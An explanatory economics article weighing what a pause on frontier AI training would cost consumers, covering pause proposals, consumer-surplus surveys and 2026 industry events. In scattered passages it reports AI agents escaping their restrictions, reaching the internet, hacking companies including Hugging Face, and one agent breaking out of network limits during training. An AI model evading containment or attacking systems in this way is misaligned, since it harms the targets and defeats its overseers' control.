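# Would a Pause on Frontier AI Training Cost Consumers Much if Existing Systems Stayed Available?

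## What a pause on frontier training is and how a cost to consumers is measured

A pause on frontier AI training is a rule or agreement under which developers stop training models above some level of scale or capability, either for a fixed period or until a regulator has safety rules ready. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most proposals would let people keep using released models and companies keep selling them. Supporters want a pause to improve safety, but whether it would do so is a separate question from what it would cost consumers.

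Campaigners for a pause usually say it would cost consumers almost nothing. PauseAI, a volunteer network, says in its *FAQ* that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal" under its proposal, as would most future models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its pause would not stop "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market." Opponents expect a heavy loss. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, called a ban on further advances "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families (ITIF 2026).

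Both claims can be true, because a person can keep every AI product they have and still miss out on a better one. The campaigners compare a pause with the present, while ITIF compares it with a future in which development continues. The remaining dispute is about how much the better products would have been worth and how soon they would have arrived.

### How a model reaches its users

When a self-employed designer asks a chatbot whether a rented desk counts as a business expense, the answer comes from a model. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds in an enormous amount of text, the model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment, and software adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Repeating this over trillions of fragments, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, produces general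 ability. The model can answer questions about deductions because the text included tax guides, court rulings and complaints from other freelancers.

In AI, "compute" refers to both the chips and the processing done on them. The Future of Life Institute noted that most researchers in 2023 considered the total compute used in a training run a good proxy for the resulting model's power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some compute threshold.

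Post-training adapts the raw model for use. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high scores. After this, the model responds to the designer with a question about which country she files in before giving an answer. Post-training also changes the model's numbers, so the drafters of a pause have to decide whether to cover it.

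At release, the developer sets a price and usage limits and puts the model into its own app or sells access to other firms, such as makers of tax software. Some developers publish the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model, and nobody can easily withdraw it.

When the designer uses the chatbot after training, a data center runs the finished model and produces her answer piece by piece, which is called inference. Her question does not change the model's numbers, but it uses chip time and electricity, so the developer keeps paying for inference long after it has paid for training.

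A training pause affects the early stages of this sequence, while a deployment ban affects the late ones. When a pause begins, the designer can still get the same answer about her desk. But she will not get next year's model, which might prepare the whole return and catch a mistake in a client's paperwork. Her current model will also become outdated because its training text won't include later changes in tax law, although the developer can give it a search tool for looking up new rules.

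### Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The idea of a pause became widely known on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, eight days earlier. The letter, which drew more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs did not pause. It also argued that society could enjoy a long "AI summer" and benefit from the systems it had while researchers made them more accurate and trustworthy.

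Later that year, a group of forecasters and specialists in catastrophic risk debated the proposal. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts that they all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. They came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above a threshold, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses would stay legal or be reviewed by a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration.

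By 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers. A release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described the moratorium as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI." It would affect more than a limit on training would, because data centers also run the inference that serves users.

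In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They argued that slowing down alone was too risky for any company or country, so they wanted the option of a pause, though they did not call for one.

On September 3, Senator Sanders (2026) demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence in *Pause AI Development NOW*. Sanders's main evidence was an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got around their restrictions, reached the internet and hacked another company. Under the bill that Sanders and Casar outlined in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. Developers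 would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

About ten days after Sanders's announcement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which made a milder demand, though many readers took it for a similar one. Amodei wrote that "Pacing does not mean halting model training." Companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he argued, models had become worth studying, and an extra year or two before they reached critical levels could greatly reduce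 the risk.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). In November, Amodei (2026) was more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

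The two September proposals would affect consumers quite differently. Amodei's would let better models keep arriving, but later. The Sanders bill would hold them back until an agency that does not yet exist has finished its rules, and no one knows how long that would take.

### Putting a price on what users have

Economists measure how much a product benefits its buyers by consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. Suppose the designer pays $20 a month for her chatbot and would pay up to $50 before going back to a search engine and the tax office's own instructions. Her surplus is $30 a month. If she used a free version that she valued just as highly, her surplus would be the full $50, even though she paid nothing. A developer's revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much its users gain.

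Nobody can observe the $50 directly, so researchers often ask people how much money they would want in return for giving up a product for a stated time. The smallest amount a person would take is called their willingness to accept. For a month without her paid chatbot, the designer's should be about $30, since she would lose something worth $50 but save the $20 fee. In practice, people often want more money to give up a thing than they would have paid to get it, so asking what they would accept and asking what they would pay may produce different figures.

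If a better model comes out at the same $20 and the designer would pay up to $58 for it, her surplus rises to $38. The extra $8 is the incremental surplus, the gain a new model brings over the best one already available. This gain depends on the new model's price as well as its quality. At $30 a month, the new model would give her a surplus of only $28, so she would stay with the old one and gain nothing from the release.

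### Why a gain that never arrives is a cost

Economists count the $8 that the designer misses by never getting the $58 model as a cost, even though her bank balance is the same and her chatbot still works. This is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when a choice is made. A landlord who leaves a flat empty for a year pays nobody, but is still a year's rent worse off than with a tenant. Similarly, if a government could have allowed a new model but forbade it, the cost to users is whatever the model would have brought them.

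Medicine shows why the convention matters. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. The cure came too late for him, though no existing treatment had been taken away, and opponents of a pause have this kind of delay in mind when they talk about cures. Whether AI would bring cures forward, and by how long, is a separate factual question.

US regulators routinely have to reason this way. Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson, a specialist in benefit-cost analysis at Harvard. Their analysts compare each rule with a baseline, the world as they expect it to develop without the rule. An agency writing regulations to carry out a pause would have to describe a world in which training continued and count what consumers would have gained in it.

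The measured cost of a pause depends partly on when the lost benefits would have arrived. In April 2025 the White House budget director reinstated federal guidelines from 1992, whose standard discount rate is 7 percent a year after inflation (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). At that rate, $100 of benefit ten years away counts for about $51 today. A high rate therefore reduces the value of the distant gains cited against a pause, such as future medicines, far more than the value of a better chatbot next year.

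There is good reason to expect a dollar of loss to hurt consumers more than a dollar of forgone gain, though the forgone gain still counts as a cost. People make plans around products they already have, which they can't do with a model that does not exist. The designer may have dropped her accountant because of the chatbot, and withdrawing it would leave her to find another accountant in the middle of tax season.

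### Three comparisons

Much of the confusion about what a pause would cost comes from switching between comparisons without saying so. The designer's invented figures show each comparison separately, on the assumption that one better model would have come out and that the old one stays at $20.

| Comparison | Her monthly surplus in each case | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause against no pause | $30 against $38 | $8 worse off |
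| Pause against today | $30 against $30 | No change |
| Pause against a ban on existing systems | $30 against $0 | $30 better off |

Only a comparison of a pause with no pause measures what the pause costs, but this is also the hardest comparison to make, because one side of it is a forecast. An article from The Conversation, reprinted by EconoTimes, raised the possibility that progress was meeting obstacles anyway, with high-quality training data harder to find and data centers hard to build, and that a pause could give companies "a convenient public reason for a plateau." If so, users would lose little from a pause. Amodei, by contrast, said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier*, also saw no sign of slowing and pointed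 to breakthroughs in frontier mathematics.

Amodei and Jain work for companies that sell the product, but results like those are hard to reconcile with the plateau. By their account, a pause that began now would sacrifice more capability per month than one that began in 2023. The loss in consumer surplus might not be larger, though, because a model can get much better at mathematics without getting much better at doing a freelancer's taxes.

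The cost also depends on how long the pause lasts. If it delays the $58 model by a year, the designer loses $96, and after that she has the model. But developers would probably have released others in the meantime. If each added another $8 a month, four models, including the first, would bring the gap to $32 a month, more than her entire surplus from the chatbot she has. A series of forgone improvements can therefore be worth more to her than the product they would have improved.

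The assurance that users keep what they have rests on a comparison with today. Even by that comparison, "no change" is an approximation. During a pause, developers could raise prices or retire old models, which would leave users worse off than they are now, or they could focus on improving existing systems, as the 2023 letter proposed.

A pause on frontier training would let consumers keep using existing systems, while a deployment ban would take those systems away. Studies of willingness to accept mostly measure the value of what consumers would keep, since they ask people how much money they would need to go without a product they already use. A large amount shows that a deployment ban would be expensive. It does not measure how much the next model would add, so opponents of a pause cannot cite it as the cost of pausing training, nor can supporters cite it as evidence that the next model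 would add little. Surveying people about the next model directly would also be a problem, because they would have to put a price on something they had never tried.

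## What a training pause stops and what a ban on deployed systems stops

Pause proposals differ enough that a chatbot could keep improving under one and barely change under another. Some also include deployment controls, which could apply to models that people already use.

### What the main proposals forbid

Several proposals set their limits in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps chips perform during training. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten times as much computing as a run of 10²⁴.

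The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute set no numerical limit and did not define "more powerful than GPT-4." The signatories did not want "a pause on AI development in general," so a company could have kept working on GPT-4. But at some point, a much-improved GPT-4 would have become the kind of system they wanted to prevent.

PauseAI's (2024) proposal for a global treaty was more specific. The treaty would ban training any general-purpose model that met any of these conditions: more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or expected abilities beyond GPT-4's. Developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety, and PauseAI accepts that this might never happen. Narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in medical images, would be exempt. An international agency would also have to approve deployments,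 as well as new training runs above a much smaller model size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. The proposal therefore combines a training pause with a licensing system for releases.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superhuman AI until someone knows how to build it safely, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

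These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train another like it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the 10²⁴ line. People could keep using those models, but for as long as the halt lasted, possibly decades, every new general-purpose model would have a smaller training budget than the ones already on the market. The limits are deliberately low because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing each year.

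The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* shortly after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. The group set out four options for a single country acting soon. The first is closest to what most people would call a pause. Frontier companies would have to use all their compute on inference for outside customers and leave idle any chips they could not use that way. The group regards this as a stopgap until there are rules that let training resume.

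Under its second option, companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves about 5 percent for making models more capable. They would also agree not to train on customer data, because otherwise they could use their customers to get around the limit. If the designer corrected her chatbot's tax advice, the company would not use the correction to train its next model.

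The third option would restrict the use of AI in AI research, without limiting compute. A company could use a model in this research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The company could still sell newer models, so the public might be using a model that its own AI researchers could not yet use for their work. The fourth option would limit existential risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and the company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month.

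Only the first of these options stops progress, while the others delay better models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) restates those others as rules about compute so that how much customers would lose can be modeled. The minimum shares would also give customers chips that would otherwise go to research. IFP, a think tank in Washington, has a similar idea, in which companies would have incentives to move compute and staff into inference and new applications if automated AI research became too dangerous. Users would wait longer for the next model but might be allowed to use the current one more.

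### Fine-tuning, small models and other hard cases

AI developers do a lot of work besides training new frontier models and running old ones. The table shows how each proposal, on its most natural reading, would treat some of that work. It includes only the first of the AI Futures Project's options because the others permit some training.

| Activity | 2023 letter | PauseAI | MIRI draft | All-inference pause |
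|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update to a released frontier model | Legal | Banned | Legal up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval above 10²² | Banned |
| New small model | Legal | Approval needed above about a billion parameters | Legal up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval above 10²² | Banned at frontier companies |
| Release of a finished model | Legal | Approval needed | Outside the training limits | Legal |
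| Better methods for running old models | Legal | Possible limits on publication | Research restricted | Legal |

PauseAI's proposal bans small updates because its text is old. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so fine-tuning one of them, even briefly on a single country's tax law, means training a system more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI may not have intended this, and a treaty could easily exempt minor updates, but the proposal does not.

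Scher and colleagues' limits leave considerable room for updating a model's knowledge. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment of text. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 10²³ FLOP would cover about 170 billion fragments, or more than a million books of 100,000 words each. A developer could add a year's tax guides and court rulings many times over. Even with 10²² FLOP, which requires no inspector's approval, the same model could train on more than 100,000 books. The limit is meant to prevent large changes to old models, such as a long run of reinforcement learning that gives them new abilities.

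Safety patches are harder to allow during a training pause, because developers often correct a model's behavior by training it. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking requests, OpenAI's new model Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training techniques in *Path to Astra* (2026). Under an all-inference pause, the company could not have used its chips to train an older model to refuse as often, though filters outside the model might have caught some of the requests. The AI Futures Project recognized this problem and would prefer to reserve some compute for safety research during a pause. It expects regulators to find this difficult, because research that makes models safer often makes them more capable too.

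An all-inference pause would also stop frontier companies from training small models that have little to do with the frontier. Training a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, on 15 trillion word fragments takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would permit with the inspectors' approval. A frontier company could not train this model under the all-inference rule, because the rule restricts how the company uses its chips and makes no exception for small models. A university or a tax-software firm could, since the rule covers only frontier companies. Consumers would still get new small models, but not from the most experienced developers.

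Companies also have finished but unreleased models, and a pause on training would not by itself keep these from consumers. A company that could use its chips only to serve customers would have a strong reason to release its best model. A pause might therefore begin with a new product, and consumers would notice the delay only after the company had run out of finished models to release. Under MIRI's draft, models that had not completed post-training could receive only up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, which might not be enough to make them as good as their developers had planned.

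Better methods for running old models can make answers cheaper or let a model do more with the same training. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep finding such methods during an all-inference pause and counts this as a weakness of the plan. PauseAI worries that "some runtime innovations could drastically change what can be done with existing models," and would consider banning their publication. Under such a ban, a company could presumably still use a method it discovered itself, but its competitors and people running open-weight models at home would not learn about it.

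Scher and colleagues go further. The treaty restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, and their commentary on it includes inference algorithms among the subjects of restricted research. Changes that don't alter a model's weights, such as better prompts, fall outside their definition of frontier methods, so some improvements to the software around a model would probably remain legal. Still, the claim that existing systems would keep improving during a pause applies much better to the 2023 letter than to this treaty.

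### What users lost in the summer of 2026

In June 2026, users experienced a limited deployment ban. A US export-control order on June 12 led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users. The company had launched them three days earlier. Its older models stayed available, and access to the new ones began to return on July 1.

Users lost the newest models for at least 19 days but kept the ones they had been using the week before. In the designer's case, which uses invented figures, a better model is worth an extra $8 a month to her, so losing it for 19 days would cost her about $5. If the order had left her without any chatbot for the same period, she would have lost about $24. These figures leave out the trouble of moving a project back for anyone who had switched it to Fable 5 in the model's first three days.

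Although this was a deployment ban, it harmed most people about as much as a 19-day delay in finishing the models would have. How much they lost depended mainly on how good the next-best available model was. A ban on a model that millions of people had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

After its agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and people kept using ChatGPT.

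The disruption to research lasted longer than those two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, and on August 18 a significant number of other workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research." The Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) wrote in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Sam Altman expected new models soon but said the halt would affect later releases. This fits the idea that a pause affects consumers late, after a company has released the models it had nearly finished.

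Users therefore lost time, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI was already slowing Astra's release on August 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1 the company confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and said only that Astra would be available "soon." Some of the delay came from protections that Astra needed before release whether or not training had stopped. OpenAI warned that the new safety checks among these protections might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

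OpenAI halted training again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that ChatGPT and the public API were unaffected. It also reported that OpenAI would abandon a training run in which an agent had escaped its network restrictions and start a new one. If so, users will have to wait for the halt to end and for the company to redo that work.

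The evidence for a training halt at Anthropic is much weaker. The same newspaper reported that the company had frozen the setup of some reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, but the article quoted no Anthropic statement confirming this. Even if the report is accurate, the halt was only partial. At least one forum post about a company-wide pause looks like fiction. Moving the engineers, if it happened, could have slowed improvements to existing products, which a rule about training would not do directly.

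OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a company can stop important training for weeks without interrupting its service, but poor evidence about a pause lasting a year or more. Astra was already well advanced when OpenAI stopped, and customers who tired of waiting could try a competitor's new model. During a general pause, every company would eventually run out of unreleased models, and customers would have nothing newer to switch to. The June withdrawal was also too short to show how users cope as their remaining models become outdated. Investors might tolerate a two-week halt but behave very differently if they expected one to last for years.

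### How much the distinction settles

A pause on training could leave existing chatbots running, but that depends on enforcement, because the same chips can often be used for both training and running models (inference). Scher and colleagues want existing versions of ChatGPT to keep running, but they would also require operators to switch off any large group of AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors could make such shutdowns less likely by limiting the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than inference does. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder because much of it consists of a model attempting problems, which is itself inference.

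A pause that governments imposed in a hurry could reduce existing services even if its terms protected them. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a domestic pause with little preparation by sending auditors into the companies. But it warns that an unprepared pause between countries that distrust each other might require each to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Users would then face shortages. The project suggests modifying data centers in advance so that they can run models but not train them.

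Scher and colleagues argue that if a model could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments would have to control inference as well as training. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were capable enough for this to be a major concern. A year later, OpenAI concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI considers its safeguards strong enough to release Astra, but PauseAI would allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities, a standard Astra seems unlikely to meet.

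So it was easier in 2023 to promise that users would keep everything they had. As released models become more dangerous, a government worried enough to stop training may also want to restrict some of them. The June order suggests that consumers could still lose little if officials acted quickly and removed only the newest model.

None of this answers the objection that users would lose later improvements. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities, among other things. They support the treaty because they think the danger of continuing is far greater, not because they think consumers would lose nothing.

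## What people gain from the AI systems they already have

During a training pause, people would keep the chatbots they already use, which are worth a lot to some of them and very little to others. The best evidence comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked users whether they would accept money to go without AI for a month (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026).

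### The survey and its totals

The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They turned away anyone who had never used generative AI. After removing unreliable responses, they had 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

The researchers offered each person a single payment to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month starting the next morning. The amount was $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500, chosen at random. People find it easier to answer yes or no than to name a price, but one answer reveals little about how much that person values the tools. Someone who turns down $20 might want $25 or $2,500. The researchers therefore estimated values for the whole group by comparing how many people refused each amount.

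They fitted a logit curve, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no choices, in which the odds of accepting depend on the logarithm of the offer. Doubling an offer from $10 to $20 changes the odds by the same factor as doubling it from $100 to $200. For March 2026, the published mean and median imply roughly this curve:

Share of users who would refuse p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ 11.48)⁰·⁴¹)

The median willingness to accept is $11.48, the price at which the share is one half. The mean is the area under the curve from zero to $500, so a user who would accept no less than $5,000 counts as only $500 in the average.

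To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve. A separate survey provided the share of adults who use generative AI, and the Census Bureau provided the population.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
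| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper is inconsistent in places. Its text also gives a 2025 median of $2.27 and user growth of 21 percent, whereas the user counts in its table give 17 percent. The table's figures are safer because the totals follow from its user counts and the abstract gives the same median, rounded to $3.40. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, the team later estimated a total of $183 billion for July 2026, with the growth since March coming from additional users.

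These totals are already net of subscription fees. The offer covered every AI tool at once, so the $172 billion estimates what American users would lose in a year under a total deployment ban, not under a training pause or the withdrawal of a single product. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues say may mean that the typical user can easily replace one tool with another.

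### Who would lose most from a ban

The mean is almost eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11. On the fitted curve, about 29 percent would refuse to do so for $100, and these users account for more than 90 percent of the total surplus. The designer's surplus of $30 a month is well above the median but far below the mean, and about four in ten users value AI more than she does.

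How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they value it. After the researchers controlled for other characteristics, the median value regular users placed on AI was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users. Using AI at work added about $9, and a paid subscription added about $3. A college degree made no significant difference. A total ban would therefore hurt frequent users most, particularly those who rely on AI for their jobs, and many frequent users have free versions.

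The gap between the mean and the median also matters to a disagreement between two economics writers. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) quotes Paul Krugman's complaint that AI is a technology for oligarchs, with "hardly any of the benefits trickling down to regular Americans," and replies that Krugman has basically ignored the benefits to consumers, among others. Smith is right that the total is large, but the median user gains less than $140 a year, and 44 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 did not use generative AI at all. Someone could reasonably conclude from those figures that AI had not yet done much for ordinary people.

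### How far to trust the totals

The survey's answers were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they really have to give something up. Hypothetical questions can understate values, although researchers often worry that they inflate them. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that people's valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the choice was real. With real stakes, the median Facebook user in 2016 and 2017 wanted $37.76 to give it up for a month, according to Brynjolfsson (2025). If AI users understated their valuations by the same factor, their true median would be about $40. But there is no particular reason to expect that factor to apply to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave a test against real behavior to future work.

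The estimated mean depends heavily on the $500 cap. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 a month and the national total to about $280 billion a year, while stopping it at $200 would lower them to about $65 and $89 billion. The curve falls so slowly that the mean would keep growing however high the researchers set the cap. They call their choice conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. However, the fitted curve implies that almost 18 percent would refuse it, so the curve may exaggerate how many people have very high valuations. The median does not depend on the cap, so it is a better guide to the typical user's valuation.

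The cap may also have changed between the two surveys. Collis's slides show a demand curve with the same $98 average as the 2025 survey, but its highest offer is $400. Joining the curve's points with straight lines gives a mean of about $98 and a median between $3 and $4, so these are probably the 2025 data, although Collis dates them to the end of 2024. Capping the 2026 curve at $400 gives a mean of about $106. On that basis, the average valuation rose by less than 10 percent, rather than the 27 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

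The number of users is also uncertain. For 2025, the researchers used February's adoption rate of 48 percent. Using the August rate of 55 percent would have made the 2025 total about $133 billion. Both totals are too low because they omit everyone over 64.

The people in the survey may have been keener on AI than most users. About a quarter said they had a paid subscription. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9 percent of US consumers were paying one of the four major providers in April 2026, which is roughly one AI user in twenty. The survey counted subscriptions paid for by employers and the card study did not, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. If the sample did contain too many enthusiasts, the survey's mean is too high. Most people can get a useful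 version of AI for free, so the small number of paying customers does not show that AI is worth little.

Multiplying a monthly value by twelve also gives only a rough annual figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people might want more than twelve times as much to go without AI for a year as for a month. The designer could put off her bookkeeping for a month but not for a year. But a long ban would give her time to find an accountant and learn to manage without the chatbot, so her loss could be smaller in the twelfth month than in the first.

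The survey leaves out most of what businesses gain. Nearly half the respondents used AI for work, and on average they said it supported about 20 percent of what they did. An employee who saves an hour might count that as a personal benefit, but would have no reason to include the employer's extra profit or the lower price a customer might eventually pay. These gains were probably still modest in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity so far appeared small. Respondents may also have forgotten about AI built into other services, such as search engines.

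The survey also leaves out harms. People may like a tool that makes them worse at their work, and may not notice the effect. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) makes this point about students, whose choices are a poor guide to their welfare if they misjudge what AI does for them. There is some evidence that students could misjudge this. In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who had unrestricted access to AI scored 17 percent lower in mathematics once they lost it, according to *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). Such a student might demand a lot of money to give up AI, and the survey would count the whole amount as a benefit.

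Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody knows their sizes well enough to say whether $172 billion is too high or too low. The evidence still strongly suggests that existing AI is worth something to consumers. Even with the cap at $200, the total would be in the tens of billions of dollars a year.

### How much of the gain companies keep

AI companies receive only a small part of the value their products create. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an op-ed in which Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, when four leading companies earned about $7 billion in the United States from generative AI. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $116 billion estimate with the research firm Gartner's forecast of about $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue.

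They relate this gap to a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the total social gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to consumers. An inventor can charge a high price for a while, but competitors usually copy the invention and prices fall.

Egan and colleagues found signs that AI is developing in the same way. Between 55 and 80 percent of a major provider's paying customers leave within a year. Consumers are also sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as interchangeable. The researchers expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus unless one company's models become much better than the others.

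If Nordhaus's figure held for AI, developers would keep about 3 percent of the gains as profit, and everyone else would gain about $32 for every dollar developers kept. A government that looked only at the profits developers lost during a pause would then badly underestimate the cost to the public. But the figure is an average over past innovations, and it measures only how a gain is divided, not how large the gain from the next model would be. If that gain were small, the public would lose little from a pause. AI revenue figures also can't be compared directly with the 3 percent, because companies spend much of their revenue on chips, electricity and staff.

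### Products that people would prefer nobody had

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A ban would take AI away from everyone, and research on social media shows how much that difference can matter.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. Users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their own TikTok accounts for four weeks, and $47 for Instagram, so by the usual measure both products made their users better off. But users were also willing to pay an average of $24 to have all participating students at their university, themselves included, deactivate TikTok, and $6 to have them all deactivate Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid something for this.

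These answers are consistent if being the only person without TikTok is worse than no one having it. The $55 includes both the value of the videos and the harm of being left out, which exists only because other students use the app. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Users who would prefer a world without the app most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

Only about half the users who started the study's surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation, and those who agreed may have liked the apps less than those who didn't. The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers could not recruit enough students at any university. But participants in the Instagram experiment had estimated about a 45 percent chance that it would, so most of them probably took the question seriously.

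Whether the finding carries over to AI depends on what people use AI for. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps and found that users still wanted to be paid, on average, to give up the apps even if everyone else would lose them too. A map is useful whether or not anyone else has one, and most chatbot use looks more like using a map. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of users looked up information and 55 percent asked for practical guidance, neither of which depends much on what other people do.

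School is different, because students compete for grades and places. In the 2025 study of AI adoption, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. As the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20 to 80 percent, the average amount parents would pay increased by about $11, or more than 60 percent. Some parents also learned that unrestricted AI use had lowered students' test scores. This made them more pessimistic about AI but barely changed what they would pay. Of these parents, 57 percent preferred a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44 percent of the parents who had heard only about its benefits.

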